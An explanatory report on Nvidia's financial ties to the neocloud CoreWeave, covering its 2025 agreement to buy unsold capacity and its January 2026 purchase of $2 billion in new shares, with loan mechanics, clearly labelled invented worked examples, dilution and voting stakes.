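# Nvidia's $2 billion investment in CoreWeave and the standalone Vera CPU, January 2026

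## The two companies and their dealings before September 2025

On 26 January 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence, announced that it had bought $2 billion of new shares in CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computers containing those chips. The companies' joint release (CoreWeave, 2026) also described a plan for CoreWeave to build, by 2030, more than 5 gigawatts of "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centers that train and run AI models. CoreWeave would be an early user of Vera, a new Nvidia processor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg the same day that Nvidia would also sell Vera on its own, as quoted in Tech Edition's *NVIDIA deepens CoreWeave partnership with early access to Vera Rubin chips*.

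By then Nvidia had been CoreWeave's supplier, its shareholder and its customer, all at once, for almost three years.

### Chips, power and neoclouds

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Computers train a model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers until its output improves. To run the model, which is called inference, they combine the numbers with a user's input. Both tasks require an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, and most of these calculations can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on screens, suits this work because it has thousands of small arithmetic units that run simultaneously. A central processing unit (CPU) has far fewer cores, but each is more versatile. It runs the operating system and ordinary programs, fetches and prepares data, and hands work to the GPUs. An AI data center needs both,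 but GPUs do most of the computing and are Nvidia's main product.

Large models need thousands of GPUs working as one machine. A cluster of 32,000 GPUs may require about 600 miles of fiber-optic cable and 80,000 connections, according to CoreWeave's March 2025 *Prospectus* for its public share offering.

The industry measures its sites by the power they can draw at any one moment, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). A count of chips would be less informative, because each new generation does more work and usually draws more power, while a site's electricity supply changes slowly and is hard to obtain. CoreWeave called access to power "a major bottleneck to the development of AI". At the end of 2024 the company ran more than 250,000 GPUs on more than 360 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. Five gigawatts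 is about fourteen times as much power as CoreWeave was using then.

CoreWeave reports its capacity in two ways. Active power is the electrical capacity already running, and only this capacity can earn rent. Contracted power is all the capacity for which the company has secured sites and electricity by contract, whether or not it is running yet. At the end of 2024, contracted power was about 1.3 gigawatts, of which more than 900 megawatts was not yet running.

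Revenue backlog is the amount customers have contracted to pay that CoreWeave has not yet earned. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* relays the company's own definition, which has two parts. The first is "remaining performance obligations", an accounting term for services that customers have committed to buy and CoreWeave has yet to deliver. The second is an estimate of further revenue from committed contracts, which depends on CoreWeave's ability to deliver the capacity. CoreWeave cannot collect most of the backlog until the machines are working.

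A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work. Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026) describes CoreWeave as one that "builds data centers and sells AI computing power", although in early 2025 it still leased most of its data center space and filled it with its own machines. Older, larger cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google designed their data centers around CPUs, for websites and databases, and can pay for GPUs with profits from other businesses. A neocloud has no such profits, so it borrows, and the main thing it can offer lenders is its customers' promise to pay.

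### One contract from signature to repayment

The amounts in this example are invented. The terms follow those that CoreWeave set out in its prospectus.

Suppose a software company signs up with CoreWeave for four years of GPU capacity at $250 million a year, or $1 billion in all. The contract is "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave's contracts of this type typically run two to five years, and they brought in 96 percent of its revenue in 2024. Customers usually prepay part of the price on signing, and these prepayments averaged between 15 and 25 percent of the contract's value across CoreWeave's active contracts. In this example, the customer prepays 20 percent, or $200 million.

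The neocloud orders its GPUs only at this point. CoreWeave generally places its orders when it signs the customer, to avoid owning machines that nobody has agreed to rent. The equipment in the example costs $600 million. The prepayment covers $200 million and a loan covers the other $400 million. A separate subsidiary takes out the loan and pledges the machines and the payments due under the contract as collateral. It draws the money in stages as the equipment is installed, so bankers call it a delayed draw term loan.

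Under a $7.6 billion facility that CoreWeave arranged in May 2024, the customer's credit rating determined what share of the equipment's cost CoreWeave could borrow. It also set the interest rate, at between 6 and 13 percentage points above a benchmark rate. A neocloud with Microsoft as its customer can therefore borrow more, and at a lower rate, than one whose customer is a start-up. The example assumes an interest rate of 10 percent.

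Installation takes about three months, after which the customer pays rent monthly. In the last part of the contract, the neocloud credits the prepayment against the bills and collects no more cash. Suppose also that the building, electricity and staff cost $60 million a year, and that the neocloud uses all its spare cash to repay the loan.

| Invented figures, $ million | Cash from customer | Running costs | Interest | Loan repaid | Loan still owed | Cash left over |
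|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 250 | 60 | 40 | 150 | 250 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 250 | 60 | 25 | 165 | 85 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 250 | 60 | 8.5 | 85 | 0 | 96.5 |
| Year 4 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

After four years the neocloud has $86.5 million and a set of four-year-old GPUs free of debt. That is a thin return on $600 million of equipment, so the investment depends heavily on what the GPUs can earn next. A new customer at half the old price would bring in $125 million a year against running costs of $60 million. If newer chips have made the old ones unrentable, the neocloud is left with little more than the $86.5 million. CoreWeave told investors that it had placed its A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model, on new contracts after the original contracts expired. If the neocloud has drawn the whole loan and the electricity arrives six months late,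 it also owes about $20 million in interest before it has collected any rent.

Under the contracts in force at the end of 2024, CoreWeave expected to recover its outlay in about two and a half years, on average. It calculated this by subtracting prepayments from the cost of the equipment and dividing the result by annual adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The same calculation for the invented contract is $400 million divided by $190 million, or 2.1 years. This excludes interest, which extends the time needed to repay the loan in the table to about two and a half years.

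The omission is large for a company that borrows as much as CoreWeave. In 2024 CoreWeave made an operating profit of $324 million, but its net interest expense of $361 million was enough to turn that into a loss. Fortune (2026) reported that net interest expense was $640 million in the second quarter of 2026.

### From Atlantic Crypto to the Nasdaq

CoreWeave began in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation. Its founders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, were former commodities traders who used GPUs to mine ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded people for performing calculations on its network. Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, but the company's large stock of chips could do other work. It changed its name to CoreWeave in December 2019 and launched its cloud platform in 2020.

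CoreWeave's early customers were mostly small visual effects companies, life science companies and AI start-ups, which rented by the hour. In 2022 long-term contracts supplied only a fifth of revenue. The following year CoreWeave's sales staff turned to a short list of very large buyers, when the success of ChatGPT had technology companies competing for GPUs. In February 2023 Microsoft signed a master services agreement, a standing contract under which a customer can place a series of orders. CoreWeave earned $81 million under it that year and $1.2 billion the next. The figures below come from CoreWeave's prospectus.

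| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16 million | $229 million | $1,915 million |
| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 16% | 35% (Microsoft) | 62% (Microsoft) |
| Data centers at year end | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| GPUs at year end | over 17,000 | over 53,000 | over 250,000 |
| Active power at year end | about 10 MW | over 70 MW | over 360 MW |

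CoreWeave's losses for 2023 and 2024 make the business look worse than it was. As the company became more valuable, so did the warrants and similar rights it had granted to investors, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a non-cash loss of $534 million in 2023 and $756 million in 2024. Its dependence on a few customers was a more serious weakness. Two of them supplied 77 percent of revenue in 2024, which Fortune (2025) listed among the "significant flags" in the company's filing for a public offering.

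CoreWeave had arranged $12.9 billion of debt by the end of 2024 to pay for this growth. Most of it came through two facilities led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar, one of $2.3 billion from July 2023 and the later $7.6 billion one.

In March 2025, shortly before the offering, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. CoreWeave agreed to give OpenAI $350 million of its shares for no cash. It counted only $11.55 billion of the contract as future revenue, a difference equal to the value of the shares. The deal allowed CoreWeave to tell investors that Microsoft would account for less than half of its future contracted revenue.

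CoreWeave's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 28 March 2025. The company and some existing shareholders sold 37.5 million shares at $40 each, raising $1.5 billion, well short of the $2.7 billion CoreWeave had earlier sought. CoreWeave received about $1.4 billion after costs. It planned to use practically all of this to repay about $1 billion of a 2024 loan and to set aside roughly $500 million as security for the $7.6 billion facility. The founders kept about 80 percent of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one.

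Constellation Research's *Coreweave's Q2* reported that at the end of June 2025 CoreWeave had nearly 470 megawatts of active power and 2.2 gigawatts of contracted power, and that OpenAI had added $4 billion to its commitment. CoreWeave's managers told investors on the quarter's earnings call that the backlog had reached $30.1 billion, twice its level at the start of the year (*Earnings call transcript*).

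### Nvidia as supplier, customer and shareholder

At the time of the offering, every GPU in CoreWeave's data centers was made by Nvidia. CoreWeave had little choice, since its customers' contracts specified Nvidia chips. It bought the chips in complete systems from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, using individual purchase orders, and warned investors that it had no long-term contract guaranteeing capacity from any supplier. Even so, it had often received new models early. It was among the first companies to use Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in large numbers, and the first cloud provider to make the later GB200 system generally available.

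CoreWeave told investors that it helped Nvidia "diversify their customer base" and get new technology to users faster. The largest cloud companies buy many Nvidia chips, but several also design their own AI chips, so a company that rents out only Nvidia chips is a more dependable buyer, provided it can fund its purchases.

Nvidia, which sells chips to CoreWeave, also became its customer on 10 April 2023, when the two companies signed a master services agreement. Nvidia submits order forms for computing, which CoreWeave supplies from its data centers. Either side may end the agreement if the other breaches it or becomes insolvent. Nvidia had paid about $320 million under the agreement by the end of 2024. According to Lockwood's notes on CoreWeave, published on a personal website, Nvidia said it used the clusters for internal research and development, so at least some of the purchases met Nvidia's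 own needs.

The payments were substantial for CoreWeave. Its second-largest customer in 2024 accounted for about 15 percent of revenue, or $290 million, and Microsoft was the only other customer to reach 10 percent. If CoreWeave earned more than about $190 million, or 10 percent of its revenue, from Nvidia's $320 million in 2024, Nvidia was that second-largest customer. The same agreement later covered a much larger commitment. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave's other customers do not take, in a deal valued at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

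Nvidia first invested in CoreWeave in April 2023, putting in $100 million. Between April 2023 and January 2024, CoreWeave sold preferred shares, which later converted into ordinary ones, at a split-adjusted price of $5.58 each. Just before the public offering, Nvidia held 17,932,460 shares, which would have cost $100 million at that price. At the offering price of $40, they were worth about $717 million. They made up 6 percent of the class of shares offered to the public but carried only 1.2 percent of the votes.

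When investors were cautious about CoreWeave's offering in March 2025, Nvidia ordered $250 million of shares at $40 each, according to press reports at the time. The order was a sixth of the entire sale. Nvidia's regulatory filing for the end of June 2025 listed about 24.3 million CoreWeave shares, worth nearly $4 billion at the market price. That was a little over 6 million more than it held before the offering, close to the number $250 million would have bought. The stake was then about 5 percent of CoreWeave's shares but still carried less than 2 percent of the votes, so Nvidia could not have directed the company by voting, and any influence it had came from its control over the supply of chips.

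Several of CoreWeave's other backers had more than one role. Magnetar was a lender, the largest holder of the publicly offered class of shares, and the manager of a fund that had put down a $230 million deposit on computing for the start-ups it invested in. Jane Street, a trading firm, was both a customer and a shareholder, and OpenAI became both in March 2025. Nvidia differed because CoreWeave spent much of its borrowed money on Nvidia's products. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's goods.

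Nvidia supplied only a small part of CoreWeave's funding before September 2025. Its two share purchases came to about $350 million, while CoreWeave had raised more than $14.5 billion in debt and equity before it went public. Most of that was debt, secured largely by Nvidia GPUs and the contracts to rent them.

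## September 2025: Nvidia agrees to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity

On 9 September 2025 Nvidia signed an order agreeing to pay for CoreWeave capacity that other customers did not rent. This gave CoreWeave a way to serve small companies, few of which can commit to the multi-year contracts it normally required before ordering GPUs. CoreWeave disclosed the order in a regulatory filing on 15 September and gave its initial value as $6.3 billion.

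### The terms

The order falls under the companies' master services agreement of April 2023. Nvidia must buy any capacity left unsold through 13 April 2032, Tomás (2025) reported in *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave’s unused cloud capacity*. This obligation is subject to termination conditions and service requirements, according to *CoreWeave stock soars after $6.3 billion cloud capacity deal with NVIDIA* (2025). Nvidia therefore bears the risk that nobody rents the machines, but probably not the risk that CoreWeave fails to get them running.

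In November, managers said on CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that an outside developer was behind schedule on a data center, which would reduce fourth-quarter results. The customer waiting for that capacity agreed to move its dates and kept the full value of its contract. CoreWeave has not said whether Nvidia would also have to accept a delay.

The price is also unknown. CoreWeave's September disclosure gave a total and an end date but no rate per GPU or per megawatt, and its managers gave none in November. The managers did not name the sites either, or say how much notice Nvidia gets before it loses capacity to another customer. CoreWeave planned to release the full contract with its third-quarter results, according to Particle.news' *CoreWeave Rallies on $6.3 Billion Nvidia Backstop for Unsold Cloud Capacity*. BamSEC, an index of company filings, lists a 15-page "Master Services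 Agreement" that CoreWeave attached to a quarterly report after removing confidential passages, but the listing does not name the customer.

Nvidia's promise is probably narrower than the one press reports described, which was to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell. On the November call, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, spoke of capacity "contracted and reserved for NVIDIA" that CoreWeave may interrupt and resell, which suggests the promise covers a particular block of machines.

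By a rough calculation, the agreement probably covered about a tenth of the more than 1,000 megawatts of contracted power that CoreWeave still had to sell at the time. Spread evenly from signing to April 2032, Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment is about $950 million a year. In the third quarter of 2025 CoreWeave had revenue of $1.4 billion while its active power rose from about 470 to 590 megawatts, which works out to roughly $10.6 million a year per megawatt. At that rate the commitment would pay for about 90 megawatts, or about 120 if the capacity opened only in spring 2027. It would pay for more if Nvidia's rate is below CoreWeave's average.

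### How capacity passes between Nvidia and other customers

CoreWeave sets up the machines and reserves them for Nvidia, then looks for other customers. When it finds one, it interrupts Nvidia's reservation and rents the machines to that customer. Nvidia pays for the machines that other customers don't rent. If the new customer leaves after six months and CoreWeave finds no replacement, the machines should return to Nvidia, which would owe rent on them again.

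CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that the agreement would let the company supply start-ups that struggle to get computing capacity. Agrawal added that such customers prefer shorter contracts and smaller initial commitments. CoreWeave could already have rented to them, but only by buying GPUs without knowing who would be using them a year later.

CoreWeave's revenue backlog includes Nvidia's whole commitment. Its remaining performance obligations, a stricter measure of future revenue, exclude the part that CoreWeave expects to resell, because Nvidia will not pay for it. Agrawal said that the contract was largely absent from remaining performance obligations, so CoreWeave evidently expected other customers to take most of the capacity. This is consistent with the totals at the end of September 2025, when backlog was $55.6 billion and remaining performance obligations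 had reached $50 billion, a gap of up to $5.6 billion.

### A site that is 60 percent sold

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose CoreWeave fills a site with 10,000 GPUs that each rent for $20,000 a year, so the site brings in $200 million a year when fully rented. Running costs are $50 million whether or not anyone uses the machines, and loan payments are $110 million. Start-ups rent 6,000 of the GPUs, and nobody wants the other 4,000.

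| Invented figures, $ million a year | Start-ups pay | Nvidia pays | Running costs | Loan payments | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sold | 200 | 0 | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| 60% sold, no agreement | 120 | 0 | 50 | 110 | −40 |
| 60% sold, Nvidia pays the full rate | 120 | 80 | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| 60% sold, Nvidia pays a quarter less | 120 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 20 |
| Nothing sold, no agreement | 0 | 0 | 50 | 110 | −160 |
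| Nothing sold, Nvidia pays the full rate | 0 | 200 | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| Nothing sold, Nvidia pays a quarter less | 0 | 150 | 50 | 110 | −10 |

With the agreement, the site makes money even though two-fifths of the machines have no outside customer. Otherwise, CoreWeave would have to take $40 million from its other business to keep up the loan payments.

How much protection the agreement provides depends on the price Nvidia would pay for unsold capacity, which is undisclosed. Intrator said that Nvidia would "fully underwrite the economics". In the example, this is true only if Nvidia pays at least 80 percent of the normal rate, because below that an entirely unsold site cannot cover its costs and its loan.

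The agreement may also affect what start-ups pay. If Nvidia will pay $20,000 for an unrented GPU, CoreWeave has little reason to rent it to anyone else for $17,000, unless the contract requires it to try. Nvidia's rate would then set a minimum rental price for these GPUs, and a neocloud without such an agreement would have to cut its prices sooner in a slump.

### What changes for a lender

The customer payments that secure CoreWeave's equipment loans come "generally from investment grade counterparties", according to the company's first-quarter report (CoreWeave, 2026). A start-up's six-month contract gives a lender much less security, because the loan may run for five years and the start-up may not last that long.

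Because Nvidia has promised to buy unsold capacity, a lender to the invented site can base its loan on what Nvidia would pay if all the start-ups left. Suppose the lender wants income after running costs to be at least 1.25 times the loan payments. If Nvidia pays the full rate, the site has $150 million a year after running costs, enough to support loan payments of $120 million. If Nvidia pays a quarter less, the site has $100 million, enough for payments of only $80 million. Without Nvidia's promise, the lender could not count on any income beyond the next few months, and would probably refuse the loan or ask for other security.

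The interest rate could fall too, because Nvidia's credit is far stronger than a start-up's. On the May 2024 facility, the difference between the best and worst customers' rates was $7 million a year per $100 million borrowed. However, in describing its loans in the first-quarter report, CoreWeave does not identify any that relies on the Nvidia agreement, so the saving is still only a possibility. CoreWeave's borrowing costs had already begun to fall before September 2025. It had closed a loan that quarter at four percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 13 for the riskiest part of the 2024 facility.

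The agreement also leaves a lender exposed because it expires in April 2032, probably excludes machines that CoreWeave has not delivered, and covers a small part of the company's business. In October 2026, Jensen Huang said that CoreWeave needed no backstop and pointed to its falling cost of capital. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* that, on the same day, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a 60 percent chance that the company would default.

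### Purchases, backstops and lease guarantees

In the same month, OpenAI placed an order of almost the same size, committing to pay CoreWeave up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. OpenAI's order was an ordinary take-or-pay purchase of computing for its own use, whereas Nvidia could pay anything from nothing to the full value of its order, depending on how much capacity CoreWeave rents to other customers.

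A lease guarantee instead requires the guarantor to pay a data center's landlord if the tenant defaults on the rent. By July 2026 Nvidia had made both kinds of commitment to support data centers, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarizes a tally by The Information.

| | When the money falls due | Who receives it | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | On the agreed dates, used or not | CoreWeave | Computing it chose to reserve |
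| Unsold-capacity agreement | When other customers leave reserved machines unrented | CoreWeave | Use of those machines |
| Lease guarantee | When the tenant defaults | The landlord | Depends on the contract; sometimes only a claim on the tenant |

The difference would matter most if CoreWeave failed. With a lease guarantee, the landlord could then collect from the guarantor. Under the unsold-capacity agreement, Nvidia pays for a service, so it would probably owe nothing further if CoreWeave stopped operating the machines. The agreement can help keep CoreWeave out of bankruptcy, but it would offer creditors little in a bankruptcy unless they could find someone else to run the site.

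### How investors and analysts read it

CoreWeave's shares rose 9 percent on the morning of the announcement, and Particle.news reported a gain of 5 to 8 percent for the day. Deutsche Bank added the stock to a list of short-term buying ideas. Barclays called the arrangement a backstop for CoreWeave's capacity and saw Nvidia's spending as a way for Nvidia to depend less on its largest customers. CoreWeave had made much the same point before its public offering.

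According to Bloomberg, Nvidia said the deal guaranteed that computing capacity would be in place when needed, and cited the long lead times for building large data centers. *Nvidia Signs $6.3 Billion Cloud Computing Deal With CoreWeave* quotes a CoreWeave spokesperson on the company's "scale, trust, and pivotal role", without a reason for the deal. Two months later, Intrator and Agrawal gave a fuller explanation involving start-ups and short contracts.

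CoreWeave's account fits the terms better. A company that needed computing capacity by a certain date would not normally let the supplier rent it to someone else. Nvidia may still find the unsold capacity useful, since some research can pause and resume, and it may pay a lower rate because of the interruptions. But an ordinary reservation would have met Nvidia's own needs if they had been the main purpose.

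The objection is that Nvidia was helping to create demand for its own products. CoreWeave buys Nvidia GPUs to fill the reserved space, and can afford them partly because Nvidia has promised to rent them if nobody else will. This is what critics call circular financing, although Nvidia need not pay CoreWeave anything if other customers rent the GPUs. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* later described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for companies that widen the market for its chips. A GPU order that Nvidia has backed in this way is weaker evidence of demand than one backed by a customer who intends to use the GPUs.

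CoreWeave replied that it had more demand than it could meet. Intrator described the contract as a disciplined way to finance computing for customers nobody had been able to reach. As evidence that GPUs hold their value, he said that a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed two quarters early, at a price within 5 percent of the original. That is encouraging, but it is one contract that CoreWeave chose to mention, and the Nvidia agreement was not designed for customers able to rent 10,000 GPUs.

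### What Nvidia has actually bought

Nvidia was already renting computing from CoreWeave for its own work before the new order. For example, Intrator said on the November call that Nvidia runs its MLPerf tests, an industry benchmark of how fast computers handle AI work, on GPUs that CoreWeave supplies.

CoreWeave's filings give only an upper limit on Nvidia's purchases in 2025. Microsoft supplied about 67 percent of that year's revenue and no other customer reached 10 percent, according to the annual report, as quoted in the online collection *Primary documents*. CoreWeave had forecast revenue of $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion for the year. Based on that forecast, Nvidia's total purchases, both for its own use and under the new agreement, were less than about $515 million.

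The limit on Nvidia's possible spending is looser for early 2026. Two unnamed customers accounted for 45 and 20 percent of CoreWeave's $2.08 billion in first-quarter revenue. If Nvidia was neither of them, it spent less than 10 percent of the revenue, or $208 million.

CoreWeave did not disclose whether Nvidia had to buy any unsold capacity in its first-quarter financial statements or management's discussion of them. In the statements, CoreWeave mentions capacity that it "has the right to resell" only as one of several deductions from remaining performance obligations, and gives no amount. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reserved machines were used by start-ups, used by Nvidia or not yet running.

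Orders from other customers were growing. Remaining performance obligations had reached $98.8 billion by the end of March 2026, and CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) put the backlog at about $104 billion three months later. But these are mostly long contracts with large buyers, so the totals are little guide to how easily CoreWeave could rent a few thousand GPUs to start-ups for six months at a time.

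CoreWeave warned in the first-quarter report that it expected to commit money to new sites, including long-term power contracts, before signing customers for them. It also warned that a worse economy could leave it with excess capacity. Nvidia would then owe the most under the agreement when its own customers were ordering fewer chips.

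## January 2026: the terms of the $2 billion share purchase

On Friday 23 January 2026 Nvidia paid CoreWeave $2 billion in cash for 22,935,780 new shares. The companies signed the purchase agreement and completed the sale that day, then announced it the following Monday. Unlike this purchase, the unsold-capacity agreement of September 2025 may never require Nvidia to pay anything.

The terms come from CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a report that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after certain important events. CoreWeave reported the share sale as complete. It separately reported a "collaboration framework", under which the two companies intend to build data centers and work together on software, subject to further contracts. CoreWeave disclosed no term that commits it to spend the $2 billion on data centers or on Nvidia's products. Press coverage often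 treated the share sale and the framework as one deal. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026), for example, described the share purchase as a move to speed up the building plan.

### Why Nvidia bought new shares

Nvidia bought new shares that CoreWeave issued for the sale, so the $2 billion went to the company. If Nvidia had bought existing shares on the Nasdaq, the money would have gone to the shareholders who sold them. At that Friday's closing price of about $93, $2 billion would have bought about 21.5 million existing shares, or fewer in practice, because such a large order would have pushed the price up.

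CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter gives the proceeds of the $2 billion sale as $1,985 million after costs, so the costs were about $15 million. For its public offering in March 2025, CoreWeave had spent $31 million on offering costs in addition to the underwriters' fees.

Unlike a loan, money from a share sale carries no interest and never has to be repaid. It also gives lenders some protection, because shareholders absorb losses first. CoreWeave had little of this protection at the end of 2025, with $3.3 billion of shareholders' equity against $49.3 billion of assets. Nvidia's purchase increased the equity by about 60 percent, although CoreWeave's $740 million loss in the first quarter then used up more than a third of the gain.

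The purchase was small compared with CoreWeave's spending. The company paid $7.7 billion for property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, so the proceeds would have covered about 23 days of that spending.

The $2 billion investment was large next to what Nvidia pays CoreWeave as a customer. CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, puts Nvidia's payments for computing at about $326 million in 2025 and $60 million in the first quarter of 2026. These are actual payments, while CoreWeave's revenue disclosures give only an upper limit. They also suggest that Nvidia was paying for little unsold capacity in early 2026. Its $6.3 billion commitment to buy such capacity averages about $240 million a quarter, four times what it paid that quarter under all its orders combined. Other customers may have taken the reserved machines, or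 many of them may not have been running yet.

### A private placement

A company must normally register new shares with the SEC before selling them and give buyers a prospectus. CoreWeave relied on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which exempts sales that do not involve a public offering. A sale to a single well-informed buyer can qualify. These exempt sales, called private placements, can be very quick, which allowed CoreWeave and Nvidia to sign and complete theirs on the same day.

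Nvidia could not immediately resell its new shares to the public because they were unregistered. Under the SEC's Rule 144, a holder of unregistered shares in a company like CoreWeave must generally wait six months before selling them publicly. For Nvidia's new shares, that period ended in late July 2026.

### The price and the discount

The 22,935,780 shares cost $2,000,000,016 at $87.20 each. The companies evidently agreed on $2 billion and a price per share, then rounded up to a whole number of shares.

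The price was $5.80, or about 6 percent, below Friday's close of about $93. Across all the shares, the discount was worth about $133 million to Nvidia.

Buyers of unregistered shares often receive a discount because they bear the risk of a price fall while they cannot sell. CoreWeave has not disclosed how it and Nvidia arrived at $87.20. The recent rise in CoreWeave's share price may explain part of the difference. CoreWeave's figures for the value of employees' stock options imply a price of about $72 at the end of 2025, so the shares had gained almost 30 percent in just over three weeks, and Nvidia paid about a fifth more than the year-end price. If the companies used an average price over several days or weeks, it would have been below Friday's close even if neither side intended a discount.

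CoreWeave's rules provided some protection against a sale on overly generous terms. Its audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, must review transactions with anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of its voting shares, and Nvidia already owned more than that. The committee may approve only transactions that are in, or not inconsistent with, the interests of CoreWeave and its shareholders. It considers, among other factors, whether the terms are commercially reasonable. CoreWeave has not published the committee's reasoning on this sale.

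### The effect on other shareholders

When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the business, which is called dilution. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, lists about 525.7 million shares of all classes at the end of January 2026. Without Nvidia's new shares, there would have been 502.8 million. Someone who owned 1 percent of CoreWeave before the sale owned about 0.96 percent afterwards.

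The financial loss was much smaller, because the company received Nvidia's $2 billion. At $93 a share, the original 502.8 million shares were worth about $46.8 billion. Adding the $2 billion in cash makes $48.8 billion, or $92.75 for each of the 525.7 million shares. By this calculation, the discount cost existing shareholders about 25 cents a share, or 0.3 percent.

The calculation values the new cash at exactly $2 billion. Shareholders would gain overall if CoreWeave used the cash to build data centers that earned a good return, and would lose more than 25 cents a share if those data centers stood empty.

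### Nvidia's stake before and after

Nvidia's *Schedule 13G/A* (2026), an ownership report it filed with the SEC on the day of the announcement, gives its holding as 47,213,353 shares. Subtracting the January purchase leaves 24,277,573, so Nvidia almost doubled its stake.

Nvidia's earlier ownership report, *Schedule 13G*, confirms the size of its order in CoreWeave's public offering. Nvidia held 24,182,460 shares soon after the offering, 6,250,000 more than just before it, which matches the reported $250 million order. Nvidia had acquired another 95,113 shares by January 2026, but its ownership reports do not give their source.

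| Nvidia's main share purchases | Shares | Price per share | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the public offering | 17,932,460 | $5.58 | about $100 million |
| Public offering, March 2025 | 6,250,000 | $40.00 | $250 million |
| Private placement, January 2026 | 22,935,780 | $87.20 | $2,000 million |

Nvidia paid an average of about $50 a share across the three purchases. The January purchase accounts for 85 percent of the money but slightly less than half the shares.

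Nvidia owned about 9 percent of CoreWeave, counting both classes of shares. The public and outside investors such as Nvidia hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while the founders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. Nvidia reported owning 11.5 percent of Class A, apparently using a slightly older share count, since CoreWeave's count for the end of January gives 11.3 percent.

| Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave | Just before the purchase | 31 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
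|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 24.3 million | 47.2 million | 47.2 million |
| Percentage of Class A shares | 6.1% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Percentage of all shares | 4.8% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Percentage of votes | 1.7% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

The "before" column uses the share count at the end of January, minus the new shares. Nvidia's percentage of the shares then fell because CoreWeave issued more, while its percentage of the votes rose slightly because the number of ten-vote shares fell by about 6.7 million.

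### Votes, board seats and the right to sell

The two classes have the same rights to dividends and to any money left over if CoreWeave closes down. They differ only in their votes, and that difference keeps the founders in control. In April 2026 Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, had 38.7 percent of the votes, and all the directors and executives together had 72.3 percent. Nvidia was the second-largest outside holder of Class A shares, after the investment firm Magnetar, but could not have changed the result of a shareholder vote on which the founders agreed.

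Nvidia also told the SEC that it did not hold the shares to change or influence control of CoreWeave. Investors must generally make this declaration to use the short Schedule 13G form. An investor seeking control must file the longer Schedule 13D and describe its plans.

CoreWeave has not disclosed any right for Nvidia to appoint a director. Magnetar had the right to nominate one under a 2024 agreement that ended in November 2025. Before CoreWeave's public offering, Nvidia, Magnetar, the founders and others had agreed to vote together on certain matters, including the election of directors. That agreement ended when the offering was completed, well before Nvidia's January purchase.

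CoreWeave has not disclosed a lock-up, which would require Nvidia to keep the shares for a set time. The only known restriction on Nvidia's selling them is therefore the one that applies to unregistered shares in general. Nvidia could avoid that restriction if CoreWeave registered the shares for resale. A May 2024 agreement with early investors lets Nvidia request registration of the shares it covers, but CoreWeave has not said whether those include the shares bought in January. The right to request registration expires four years after CoreWeave's public offering, or sooner for an investor that can already sell all its covered shares freely within three months.

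When the trading firm Jane Street bought about $1 billion of new CoreWeave shares in April 2026, CoreWeave explicitly gave it limited "piggyback" rights, which let an investor add its shares to a registration the company is already making. CoreWeave mentions no such right in its description of the Nvidia sale.

These points come from CoreWeave's summaries. CoreWeave did not attach the purchase agreement to the 8-K, so the contract could contain other terms. The summaries still show that Nvidia bought a substantial financial interest with few votes. Nvidia's power over CoreWeave continued to come mainly from supplying GPUs.

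### What the collaboration framework commits the companies to

The companies gave four aims for the framework in CoreWeave's joint release with Nvidia, under the words "The companies intend to":

- CoreWeave would develop and run AI factories using Nvidia's computing technology.
- The companies would use Nvidia's "financial strength" to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and shell, meaning sites, electricity and empty buildings, more quickly.
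- They would test CoreWeave's software and system designs, and work towards including them in the designs that Nvidia recommends to other customers.
- CoreWeave would be an early user of several generations of Nvidia equipment, including the Rubin computing platform, Vera CPUs and BlueField storage systems.

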